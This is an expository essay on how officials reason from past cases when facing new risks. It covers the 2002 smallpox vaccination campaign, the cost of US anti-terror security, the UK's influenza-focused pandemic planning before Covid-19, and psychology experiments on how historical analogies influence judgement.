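The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and the disease last spread naturally in 1977. The fear that Iraq or terrorists might hold the virus revived interest in vaccination. In December 2002 Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about 500,000 people and that the states would offer the vaccine to up to 500,000 health workers in the first stage. Officials planned to extend the offer later to as many as 10 million health and emergency workers. Bush said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

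The military could order people to take the vaccine and gave it to more than 450,000 by the following summer. The states had to find volunteers, and by the end of 2003 they had vaccinated fewer than 40,000 health workers, about 8% of the first target. Many hospitals and nurses declined from the start because the vaccine has well-known side effects, no cases of smallpox had appeared, and Congress did not pass a compensation scheme until April. In March doctors reported inflammation of the heart in some recipients, and several others died of heart attacks, although investigators could not establish that the vaccine was to blame. The invasion of Iraq then removed the most specific reason for the campaign.

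No attack came, so the campaign was a false alarm, and the result looks like the swine flu programme on a smaller scale. The planning was better in one respect, because the government bought enough vaccine for the whole population and kept most of it in storage, which Ford's officials had refused to do in 1976. Storage also made more sense for smallpox, because the vaccine still protects most people if they receive it within about three days of exposure. The weak part of the plan was the stage beyond the first response teams, which would have exposed millions of people to a risk that doctors could measure in order to reduce one whose probability nobody could estimate.

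### What the security spending had to prevent

John Mueller, who had argued that nuclear weapons were not what kept the peace in the Cold War, later studied terrorism with Mark Stewart, an Australian engineer. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) they estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. Nobody knew how many attacks the extra spending prevented, so they asked how many it would have to prevent to pay for itself.

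They assumed that the extra measures cut expected losses by 45 percentage points beyond what the older measures already achieved. An attack like the attempted Times Square car bombing of 2010 would have cost about $100 million if it had succeeded, so the extra measures would save $45 million for each such attack. The $75 billion in yearly spending would therefore pay for itself only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

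One objection is that nobody can see the attacks that security prevents, since plotters who give up because they expect to fail leave no record. Benjamin wrote in *Two Years After 9/11* that the absence of another catastrophe might mean that the country had won a short respite. Mueller and Stewart's method partly answers this objection because it does not need a count of prevented attacks. It tests only whether the number that security would have to prevent is believable, and four car bombs a day is not.

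A more serious difficulty is choosing a typical attack. By the same calculation, the spending would break even if it prevented about five attacks in six years at $200 billion each, or one nuclear explosion in thirty years at $5 trillion. Readers who think terrorism is mostly small bombs will find the spending absurd, and those who think 11 September opened a new class of attack may find it reasonable. The calculation cannot settle which view is right, because its result depends on the choice of reference class, which analysts were already disputing in the 1990s.

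Mueller and Stewart's estimates are more useful for comparing individual measures. In an earlier study of aviation security, they put the cost of strengthening cockpit doors at about $800,000 for each life saved and the cost of armed air marshals at $180 million. The doors are worth having whether or not the threat is new, since they stop old-fashioned hijackers as well as suicidal ones.

### Why the outcome does not decide it

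The United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of 11 September. One would expect this if that attack was an extreme result of a familiar kind of danger, but also if the danger was new and the measures against it worked. The plots that police have uncovered since do not settle the matter either. Mueller thinks most of the plotters were amateurs, but more capable ones may have died in Afghanistan or abandoned their plans.

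The view that the threat was new also combined several claims, and some have held up better than others. Its supporters were right that some terrorists wanted mass killing and had no interest in negotiation, which the FAA's analysts had missed. So far, they have been wrong to expect terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction. Crenshaw told CTC Sentinel (2026) that the worst attacks of recent years, including Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, had not involved very exotic methods, and that the 11 September plotters had adapted old ones. She added that scholars were still arguing about whether religious motives make terrorists more destructive.

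The response to the attacks also changed the threat. Crenshaw credits the campaigns since 2001 with severely diminishing al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS), the group that later seized much of Iraq and Syria. But she thinks the invasion of Iraq created the conditions in which al-Qaeda revived there and ISIS emerged. If she is right, policies that treated the threat as a break with the past led to some of the later violence that seemed to confirm that view.

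## Covid-19: a coronavirus met with an influenza plan

After 2001, American officials set aside much of what they knew about terrorism because they thought the threat was new. British health officials spent the following years preparing for a pandemic like past influenza pandemics. In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, found a cluster of pneumonia cases, which scientists traced to a new coronavirus. Most coronaviruses that infect people cause colds, but one had caused severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which reached many countries in 2003 before health workers stopped it. By June 2023, official figures linked the new disease, Covid-19, to more than 225,000 deaths in the United Kingdom.

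Heather Hallett, a former appeal judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### One worst case for each danger

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, kept a classified assessment of the emergencies that might hit the country. Its officials grouped similar dangers and described each group with a single "reasonable worst case scenario", a bad but plausible example with estimates of how likely it was and how much harm it would do. Departments and local services planned for these examples, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied them.

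Infectious disease had two scenarios. The last assessment before Covid-19 used these figures:

| | Pandemic influenza (2019 scenario) | Other new infections (2019 scenario) | Covid-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 | 22 million official cases |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | about 226,000 |
| Control measures | None assumed | Basic contact tracing ends the outbreak | Lockdowns, then mass testing and vaccines |

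The earlier assessments were similar. Those of 2014 and 2016 assumed 750,000 deaths from influenza and at most 1,000 from another new infection.

In 2018 officials told Matt Hancock, the new Health Secretary, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that one might kill 750,000 people. Multiplying these gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. An outbreak on the scale of the second scenario would kill 200 people a year even if it happened annually, so a planner with a limited budget would naturally spend nearly all of it on influenza. The 22,500 is too high because it combines the chance of any pandemic with the death toll of a very bad one, much as American officials had done in 1976. But even a tenth of it would be eleven times the 200 for other infections.

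The figure of 200 was the weak one. The Department of Health based it on SARS, which infected about 8,100 people worldwide and produced one confirmed case in Britain. The department's expert committee had called a new infection of this kind "likely" but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further, yet the department used SARS as its only model.

SARS was unusually easy to contain because few people carried it without symptoms, so health workers could find most of the carriers. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by another coronavirus, appeared in 2012 and also remained rare. Two cases are weak evidence, because even if half of all dangerous new coronaviruses could cause a pandemic, there would be a one in four chance that two in a row stayed small. SARS and MERS may also not have been the only relevant cases. Hallett's table of past outbreaks lists the cause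 of the 1889–94 pandemic, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK, as either influenza or a coronavirus.

The risk assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it but received only an agency's interim plan from 2003 and an internal document on MERS from 2014. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### Planning to cope

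The UK's only national pandemic strategy in 2020 was the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* of 2011. The Department of Health had written it after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which turned out to be mild. Its planners assumed that in a severe pandemic half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million.

The UK's influenza planners thought that containing a new virus abroad or on arrival would almost certainly be impossible, and that local restrictions could not reliably buy time. The strategy therefore dealt mainly with the consequences of its spread. Hospitals would limit themselves to emergencies, and local services would cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Healthy people would carry on as normally as possible, with basic precautions, and the government would rely on people to follow its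 advice voluntarily. When officials said the UK was well prepared, Hallett writes, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them.

Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. But the two errors are hard to separate, because the doctrine came from planning for influenza. Influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, so tracers have little time to reach the people a patient has met. Manufacturers also know how to make a vaccine against a new strain within months, and the government had stockpiled antiviral drugs. Covid-19 took longer to pass from person to person, and at first there was no vaccine or drug for it, so containment was more feasible and more valuable. The planners were probably too pessimistic even about containing influenza, which almost disappeared worldwide in the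 winter of 2020–21 while countries restricted contact and travel to control Covid-19.

### What nobody rehearsed

In October 2016 more than 950 officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. They found that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Because the exercise began in the seventh week, they could not practise stopping the virus at the start.

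The following February a committee of ministers agreed that the government should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, look at pandemics with different characteristics, and study more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the exercise, but the board's work plan left out all three proposals. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. According to Hallett, no exercise in any of the four nations tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

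Officials had come closest to planning for a coronavirus in February 2016, with a smaller exercise called Alice. Its scenario began with three MERS patients and grew to 50 cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before and discussed quarantining people in hotels. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The department assigned none of the twelve to anyone and never completed the paper or the comparison. It also suspended a separate project on quarantine in East Asia while deciding which work to prioritise.

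After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the government created a system for dangerous new infections, with contact tracing and special treatment centres. The centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in all. The influenza planners, who thought about millions of patients, needed the Ebola planners' knowledge of how to trace and isolate them, and the Ebola planners needed to think on the same scale.

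### Early 2020

Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but the country had no widespread testing, tracing or isolation for several months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, which summarises the inquiry's November 2026 report. In March officials stopped testing and tracing in the community because they had too few tests and too little capacity to process them. Public Health England, the agency in charge, had never planned for mass testing or tracing. Its chief executive told the inquiry that a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new infection had meant a few hundred people.

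The inquiry found that hospitals also wrongly assumed, in their early infection control, that Covid-19 spread by physical contact rather than through the air (The Irish Times, *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds*, 2026).

In mid-March, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody tried to slow the virus. The government's influenza scenario had included a higher number of deaths for years. Ministers had accepted that scenario for planning, but they were unwilling to let so many people die, and on 23 March they ordered people to stay at home. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, later told the inquiry that it would have helped to reconsider whether the country should let influenza spread through the population.

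Officials effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, said the government improvised lockdown, with no guidelines on when to start one and no clear idea of what it would achieve. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, said that, as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for asking everyone to stay at home for months.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

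Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have expected it. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale foreseeable. One of her expert witnesses, Jimmy Whitworth, said such a pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

Whitworth said this in 2023, with hindsight, but some of the warnings are much older. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that nobody should assume that SARS was unlikely to return or that a further outbreak would be controllable. He asked for more local laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and warned against quick fixes in the middle of each emergency. The same year, officials at a SARS exercise in Northern Ireland asked for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread.

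Hallett is more moderate about how the government should have responded to such warnings. She agrees with Whitworth and another expert that nobody could reasonably expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale, and she notes that false alarms can cost a great deal and make people cynical. Her main complaint is that the government had no scenario for a large outbreak of a new infection other than influenza.

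Covid-19 was also a poor example of a break with the past, because testing, tracing and isolation are old measures and they worked against it where health services could do enough of them. The British government broke with its own past planning in March 2020, when it dropped its plan and began to improvise.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS home to South Korea from the Middle East. It spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Parliament then gave health officials the power to trace an infected person's movements through phone and bank card records. The government created a fast procedure for approving test kits in an emergency, added isolation beds, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand quickly.

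South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later officials asked manufacturers to develop tests, and on 4 February they approved the first kit. By early March laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day. Masks were scarce, however, and the government had to ration them from 9 March.

Taiwan had learned from SARS, which spread to its hospitals in 2003. The authorities sealed one hospital in Taipei with patients and staff inside. Legislators strengthened the communicable disease law, and in 2004 the government opened a national command centre to coordinate agencies during an epidemic. On 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan announced its pneumonia cases, officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. They activated an epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan's first confirmed case. The government had about 44 million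 surgical masks and roughly 1,100 isolation rooms. It banned mask exports on 24 January and began rationing masks on 6 February. Hallett reports that Taiwan also expanded testing quickly and quarantined people who might have been exposed.

By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan (about 0.3 per million), about 900 in South Korea (about 17 per million) and more than 70,000 in the UK (over 1,000 per million).

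### Other explanations for the difference

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, but most of the UK is on an island too. Taiwan's closeness to China, and the many people travelling between them, should have put it at a disadvantage. Being an island helps mainly if the government controls arrivals.

Taiwan restricted entry early, and this probably explains a good part of its result. Border control explains much less about South Korea, which from 4 February barred foreigners who had been in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, but let in most other travellers from China. The inquiry calls Britain's lack of widespread border measures a "missed opportunity". According to LBC, Hallett thinks that suspending flights from China in February could have given Britain valuable time. This seems doubtful, because geneticists later traced more than a thousand separate introductions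 of the virus into the UK, most of them from Spain, France and Italy and very few from China. Her other suggestion, fourteen days of isolation for all arrivals, would have dealt with those too.

Chance also played a part, but South Korea was not lucky. In February an infected member of a church in the city of Daegu became part of an outbreak that grew to thousands of cases, but the country brought it under control within weeks without a national lockdown.

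A past outbreak seems neither necessary nor sufficient for handling a new one well. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, yet Covid-19 killed more than 15,000 there in 2020, about 400 per million. Australia had only a handful of SARS cases and lost about 35 people per million to Covid-19 that year. The inquiry found Singapore, which had suffered from SARS, better prepared than the UK, but it found the same of Australia and Germany. South Korea and Taiwan benefited from their outbreaks because they had responded with laws, laboratories and staff, and because, as Hallett notes, officials there believed they could halt a virus.

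Two successful countries are too few to determine how much each measure contributed, and their residents also adopted masks more readily than Europeans did. Their containment did not last. Both had very large waves of infection in 2022, and Taiwan's killed more than 10,000 people. By then most people had been vaccinated and the virus had become less deadly, so the delay saved many lives.

### The defence of influenza planning

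British planners were right that influenza was the most likely cause of a pandemic. Experts across the Western world agreed, and Hallett accepts that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. Her table lists five influenza pandemics since 1918 and no pandemic before 2019 that was definitely caused by a coronavirus. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the inquiry that her staff could not realistically have planned for many different pandemics, and that she thought it better to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly.

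Some of the work on influenza did carry over. After Exercise Cygnus, officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and they used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. The government's influenza modellers switched to the new virus. There was also a stockpile of protective equipment, and the department's most senior official said that the country as a whole never ran out, although some hospitals and care homes did. But the inquiry later found that only about a third of the face masks stored in England were usable, and that Scotland had none of the respirator masks that many staff needed, according to UKNIP's *Covid Inquiry finds billions wasted on PPE as NHS entered pandemic unprepared*. One of the most valuable preparations came from outside influenza planning. After Ebola, the government had set up a network to fund vaccines for neglected diseases,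 and the network supported work at Oxford on a MERS vaccine that scientists adapted for Covid-19.

The defence is good on priorities but weaker on the budget, because the most likely threat can deserve most of the money without deserving all of it. Suppose an official in 2018 had put the chance of a severe non-influenza pandemic at only 1% a year. The government spent about £376 billion because of Covid-19, so the average cost to the state would have been about £3.8 billion a year. A testing and tracing system that cut this by a tenth would have been worth up to £376 million a year, not counting any lives saved. Such a system has costs beyond its budget, though. During one week of the pandemic, some 4.5 million adults were isolating at home, many because of alerts from a contact-tracing app, and the inquiry found that this directly affected the economy.

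The planners' claim of flexibility is harder to defend. They had described an influenza plan as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but nobody had checked which parts would work against other diseases. The antivirals would not, and the advice to let the virus run its course depended on a vaccine arriving within months.

### Disease X

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of diseases that urgently need research. The name is a placeholder for an infection not yet identified in people that could cause a pandemic. Covid-19 fit that description when it appeared.

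Planners can consider what properties an unknown virus might have, even though they cannot order a vaccine against it. It could spread through the air, by touch, in water or by insects. People might pass it on before they feel ill, as with Covid-19, or only afterwards. Hallett wants planners to combine such properties into scenarios, with death rates ranging from 0.01% to 10% of patients, and to work out in advance which measures would be proportionate in each. Closing schools for months might be excessive in the mildest scenario but an obvious step in the worst. Most scenarios would require some of the same resources, such as laboratories that can develop a test and enough machines and staff to run it for millions of people.

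Because Disease X is a placeholder, nobody can say how likely it is or how bad it would be. Listing it may also change nothing. A year after the World Health Organization added it to its list, the British assessment still allowed for 200 deaths from a new infection other than influenza.

### The position in late 2026

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. They included replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios, holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, bringing in outsiders to challenge official advice, and creating an independent statutory body for emergencies. The government had already added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment in 2022, which she welcomed as a start.

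The UK government published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, replacing its influenza strategy from fifteen years earlier. The measures promised in its announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, include larger stocks of chemicals and equipment for laboratory testing. Ministers told Parliament that all four nations had endorsed the strategy's principles but would make their own plans (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

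The strategy aims to improve capabilities in stages up to 2030 and covers different kinds of pandemic. But the UK government states that the strategy is not a response plan and does not set out who would do what. Hallett had criticised the 2011 strategy for failing to weigh possible measures against each other in advance, and a strategy for building capacity does not settle when a government should close schools or order people to stay at home. FPH (2026), the professional body for public health, calls the strategy an important step forward but wants clearer governance and a sustained workforce.

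In autumn 2025 the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest non-military exercise in its history. Over several weeks, officials from every department and local services responded to an imaginary outbreak of an enterovirus, a type of virus that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The choice is encouraging because they had to practise with something other than influenza or a coronavirus. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website says the lessons should apply to other diseases and ways of spreading. Officials had made a similar assumption about influenza, so this claim needs checking against the full results, which the government has promised for winter 2026.

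Later inquiry reports have added detail to the first. The sixth, in October 2026, found that adult social care had been an afterthought in pandemic planning, according to EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Care Home Failures as Families Describe Anger* (2026). The seventh found that the testing system ministers eventually built was "extremely effective", which supports Hallett's advice to keep its essential parts ready for reuse. The final report is due by summer 2027.

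People disagree about whether the UK is now better prepared. In IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic*, a solicitor for bereaved families argues that the country is less able to make vaccines than at the start of 2020. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* points to a new vaccine factory that the American company Moderna has opened at Harwell in Oxfordshire. The factory makes mRNA vaccines, which proved quick to adapt to a new virus in 2020, but in a new pandemic it would help only after months of trials. Until then the country would again depend on testing, isolation and decisions about restrictions.

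## Experiments and field studies on how planners use past cases

American officials in 1976 cited the 1918 pandemic, and British officials later relied on scrapie and SARS. The files show which past case they had in mind, but it is hard to tell from them whether the comparison shaped the decision or only gave officials a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to separate these possibilities by giving people the same problem with different reminders of the past.

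### Reminders that should not matter

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which a totalitarian country threatened a small democracy, and asked how the United States should respond. He included details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam but had no bearing on the right answer. In one version, refugees escaped in railway boxcars and officials held their briefing in a hall named after Winston Churchill. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in a hall named after Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version leaned more towards intervention, but the sample was too small to measure the effect precisely.

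Gilovich found something similar among people judging their own field. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The comparison influenced them despite their professional experience, though the effect would probably be smaller at work, where a coach normally watches a player before judging him.

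Later experiments suggest why such details have an effect. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) reviews this work and reports that superficial resemblances largely determine which past case comes to mind. Once people have a case to consider, they compare its causes with those of the new situation fairly well. A planner may therefore reason carefully about the wrong case because a better one never came to mind.

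In the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler, and to say who or what corresponded to Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush. Many students knew too little about the Second World War to answer fully, so the main analysis covers 42 of them. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of the Second World War, and 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with another. The choice also affected the other answers. Among students who gave an answer for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had matched the United States with itself chose Britain, but none of those who had matched the United States with Britain did.

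In February and March, 76 other students each received one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but different in emphasis. Among the 50 students with usable answers, the history that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies led 11 to choose Roosevelt and the United States and one to choose Churchill and Britain. The history that stressed Churchill and Britain led 11 to choose Churchill and Britain and two to choose Roosevelt and the United States. The other two histories emphasised a leader from one country and the war effort of the other, but 86% of the students who read them still paired the leader with his own country.

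People therefore tend to adopt the features of a past case together, and whoever writes the briefing can influence which set they adopt without saying anything false. British planners who used SARS as their model for new infections similarly assumed both a small death toll and easy containment. Spellman and Holyoak write that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say "the United States went to war over an analogy". They did not test this claim, because they told the students in their experiments to accept the comparison with Hitler. Bush also had other reasons for war, including the Gulf's oil.

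### Whether a comparison persuades

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested whether a historical comparison makes the public more confident in a decision. They ran three experiments on 4,444 Americans, using crises set in 2030. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president announces a strong military response. Some randomly chosen participants also read that he had cited the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Other scenarios paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban missile crisis, and the killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar with the war in Bosnia.

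On average, a comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised the share who thought the policy would succeed by about the same amount, and the share with a favourable view of the president's qualities, such as competence, by 14 points. So people may have treated the comparison partly as a sign that the president was competent.

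The effect depended on what the comparison supported. When the president ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites and cited Vietnam or the American war in the Philippines, confidence did not clearly rise. Those wars were reasons not to overthrow Iran's government, which he had already ruled out, but they did not show that a limited strike would work.

Most of these comparisons were with a president who gave no reason, so the 7.4 points might reflect only the effect of giving one. In their third experiment, Blair and colleagues therefore had the president cite either his gut feeling or expert advice. Citing Munich persuaded people more than citing gut feeling did, but it was not clearly more or less persuasive than citing expert advice.

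*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested whether lessons from the past lead people to expect history to repeat itself. Some participants read that the harsh Treaty of Versailles had helped to cause the Second World War, and others read that leniency at Munich had. In what looked like an unrelated study, they then read an invented newspaper article that described the American approach to the nuclear deal with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If participants applied the lesson, those who had read about Versailles should be more pessimistic about an uncompromising approach, and those who had read about Munich should be more pessimistic about a conciliatory one.

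Ghilani and colleagues scored expectations of Iran's behaviour from –100 to 100. Among 132 mostly Belgian students, readers of the Versailles text were about 20 points more pessimistic after the uncompromising article than after the conciliatory one. Readers of the Munich text were about 4 points more pessimistic after the conciliatory article. This pattern did not appear among the 392 British adults in the repeat study, who were six or seven points more hopeful about the conciliatory approach whichever text they had read.

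Two further experiments were about the Catalan independence referendum and Italy's part in the fight against ISIS. Across all four experiments, the lesson shifted predictions by only 0.08 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The shift was 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation.

People may be even harder to sway on a subject they have argued about for years. In April 2011, six weeks after the Fukushima accident, Greenpeace hung a banner in New York's Grand Central Station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant north of the city. Boscarino (2016) took her paper's title from the banner and tested a related comparison in a survey of 2,544 American adults. One group answered questions about nuclear power without an introduction. Others first heard about Fukushima, either alone or with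 a comparison to Chernobyl or to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Overall, the reminders of past accidents did not make people more opposed to nuclear power or more likely to call it unsafe. Republicans who heard about the accidents were more likely to call nuclear power safe (75%) than Republicans who did not (65%), the opposite of what Boscarino expected. She suggests that they were defending a view they already held. But the introduction also mentioned that some people still considered nuclear power a reliable domestic source of energy, so Republicans may have responded to that argument.

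Hearing about past accidents did make people living within 50 miles of a nuclear plant more cautious. Among them, 28% of those who heard about the accidents wanted more nuclear power, compared with 34% of those who did not. However, Boscarino tested several subgroups, so one or two differences of this size could be due to chance.

The results are easier to reconcile if comparisons influence people most when they have no settled opinion. The invented crises set in 2030 were new to everyone, whereas Americans had been discussing nuclear power for decades. Ghilani and colleagues' result for less informed people also fits this explanation, but Blair and colleagues found that the effect hardly varied with people's knowledge of foreign policy. A new danger is more like the invented crises than like nuclear power, so the first comparison officials hear may matter a good deal.

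### Unfamiliar risks and dreaded ones

Some people may worry about a danger because it resembles nothing they know. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of surveys on this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one, small groups of Americans ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

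Slovic and his colleagues had people rate many hazards on qualities such as newness, visibility and control, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Ordinary people's judgements of risk followed dread most closely. Unfamiliarity alone had much less effect, and people were fairly relaxed about microwave ovens, which were new and poorly understood but not dreaded. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths per year and had little to do with either dimension.

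This difference matters when a risk breaks with the past. A new danger has killed few people, so an expert who counts yearly deaths will rank it low when its future is least certain. Slovic thought the public had a point, because an accident in an unfamiliar system can warn of worse to come, while a train crash with many deaths may reveal nothing new. But the public's dread of a technology such as nuclear power is a poor guide to how likely accidents are.

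In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and relief afterwards. People who had suffered from storms, floods or other disasters did not allot more to preparation than others, whether the researchers used respondents' own accounts or records for the places where they lived. People who thought future disasters more likely did not support preparation significantly more either. Patience, measured separately, was a better predictor of support for preparation.

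Information about the options did change opinions. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage and randomly set its cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support depended on the price, and a second experiment showed that information on effectiveness mattered too. People with more experience of disasters responded much like everyone else. Remembering a disaster apparently does not help people judge which measures are worth paying for. This may help to explain why Canada benefited so little from its experience of SARS, while South Korea benefited from MERS after using the experience to improve its laws and laboratories.

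### Korea and Munich in the Vietnam debate

In July 1965 President Johnson had to decide whether to send large numbers of American troops to fight in South Vietnam. Some advisers compared the situation with Munich, and many with Korea, where the United States had fought from 1950 to 1953 to stop a communist conquest of South Korea. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to find out whether these comparisons influenced the decision.

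Khong argued that an analogy helps a policymaker answer six questions, which Boscarino lists: what kind of situation this is, what is at stake, what the possible solutions are, how likely each is to succeed, whether each is morally right, and what dangers each carries. If officials had used the Korea analogy only to justify policy in public, they should have dropped it in private. They kept using it there, which Khong took as evidence that they also reasoned with it.

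His best evidence concerns the particular option Johnson chose. A general wish to stop communism would have supported any of several plans for escalation, including much heavier bombing of North Vietnam. In Korea, American troops had saved the South, but China had entered the war after they advanced towards its border. The lesson was narrower, to intervene without provoking China again. Johnson sent troops in stages and kept the bombing limited.

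George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, had attacked the comparison with Korea in October 1964. South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, and its enemy had invaded openly across a border, but South Vietnam had a weak government and a rebellion inside the country. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the better guide. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memorandum on how the American position differed from the French one. Officials examined the French comparison, which they disliked, much more closely than the Korean one, which they liked.

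This is also a problem for Khong's explanation. Advisers who already wanted to fight had good reason to prefer the Korean analogy, and people argue for their positions in private meetings as well as in public. The memory of Korea probably helped shape how the United States intervened, but it is less certain that Johnson would have stayed out without it.

### Listing likenesses, differences and presumptions

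Neustadt, who had studied the swine flu programme, and the historian Ernest May wanted to make officials use history better, since they would use it anyway. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended starting with the present situation and writing down what is known, what is unclear and what the planner merely presumes. Then, for every past case that comes to mind, the planner lists its likenesses to the present and its differences from it. For BSE in 1988, the lists might have looked like this:

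| List | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Known | BSE kills cattle, and feed spreads it |
| Unclear | Whether it came from sheep, and how many healthy-looking cattle carry it |
| Presumed | Scrapie would still be harmless to people after passing through cattle |
| Likenesses to scrapie | Similar brain damage, and a long delay before symptoms |
| Differences from scrapie | A different host, and two years of experience instead of two centuries |

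The method would have put the weakest step of the officials' argument on a separate line, where someone might have asked for evidence, though it would not have told them whether beef was safe. Neustadt and May also wanted planners to test each presumption by asking what odds they would give on it and, as Alexander had asked in 1976, what new facts would change their minds. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) similarly recommends that people who compare Ukraine with Czechoslovakia in 1938 ask what evidence would make the comparison implausible. It adds that anyone who draws the comparison must treat the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, as unimportant.

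Neustadt and May based their advice on case histories and on teaching officials at Harvard, not on trials. The laboratory work gives some reason to think the advice would help. If surface details determine which case comes to mind, considering several cases makes a planner less dependent on the first. And if people adopt a case whole, listing the differences makes them examine its parts. But the Vietnam debate shows how little such a list can achieve once officials have taken sides. Ball had given his colleagues a good list of differences between Korea and Vietnam, and they went ahead anyway. The exercise is likely to work best early, before anyone has a policy to defend.

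### When yesterday's routine is the past case

Most employees compare their situation with the last ordinary day, never with Munich or 1918. Kaplan and Leonard argue that this comparison can mislead them too.

NC State's *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*, a summary of the article in which Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes proposed "chief worry officers", explains how this happens. People notice what confirms their beliefs and dismiss small departures from the normal. Standard procedures and groupthink among leaders reinforce the habit, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. After earlier shuttles came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable.

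Kaplan and his co-authors trace new risks to much the same sources as Howitt and Leonard did, and use Boeing's 787 airliner as an example of several ordinary breakdowns happening at once. The plane's suppliers, materials and processes were nearly all new. It had seven costly delays, and was then grounded for several months after battery fires. They think the number of new elements alone should have led a senior risk manager to expect trouble.

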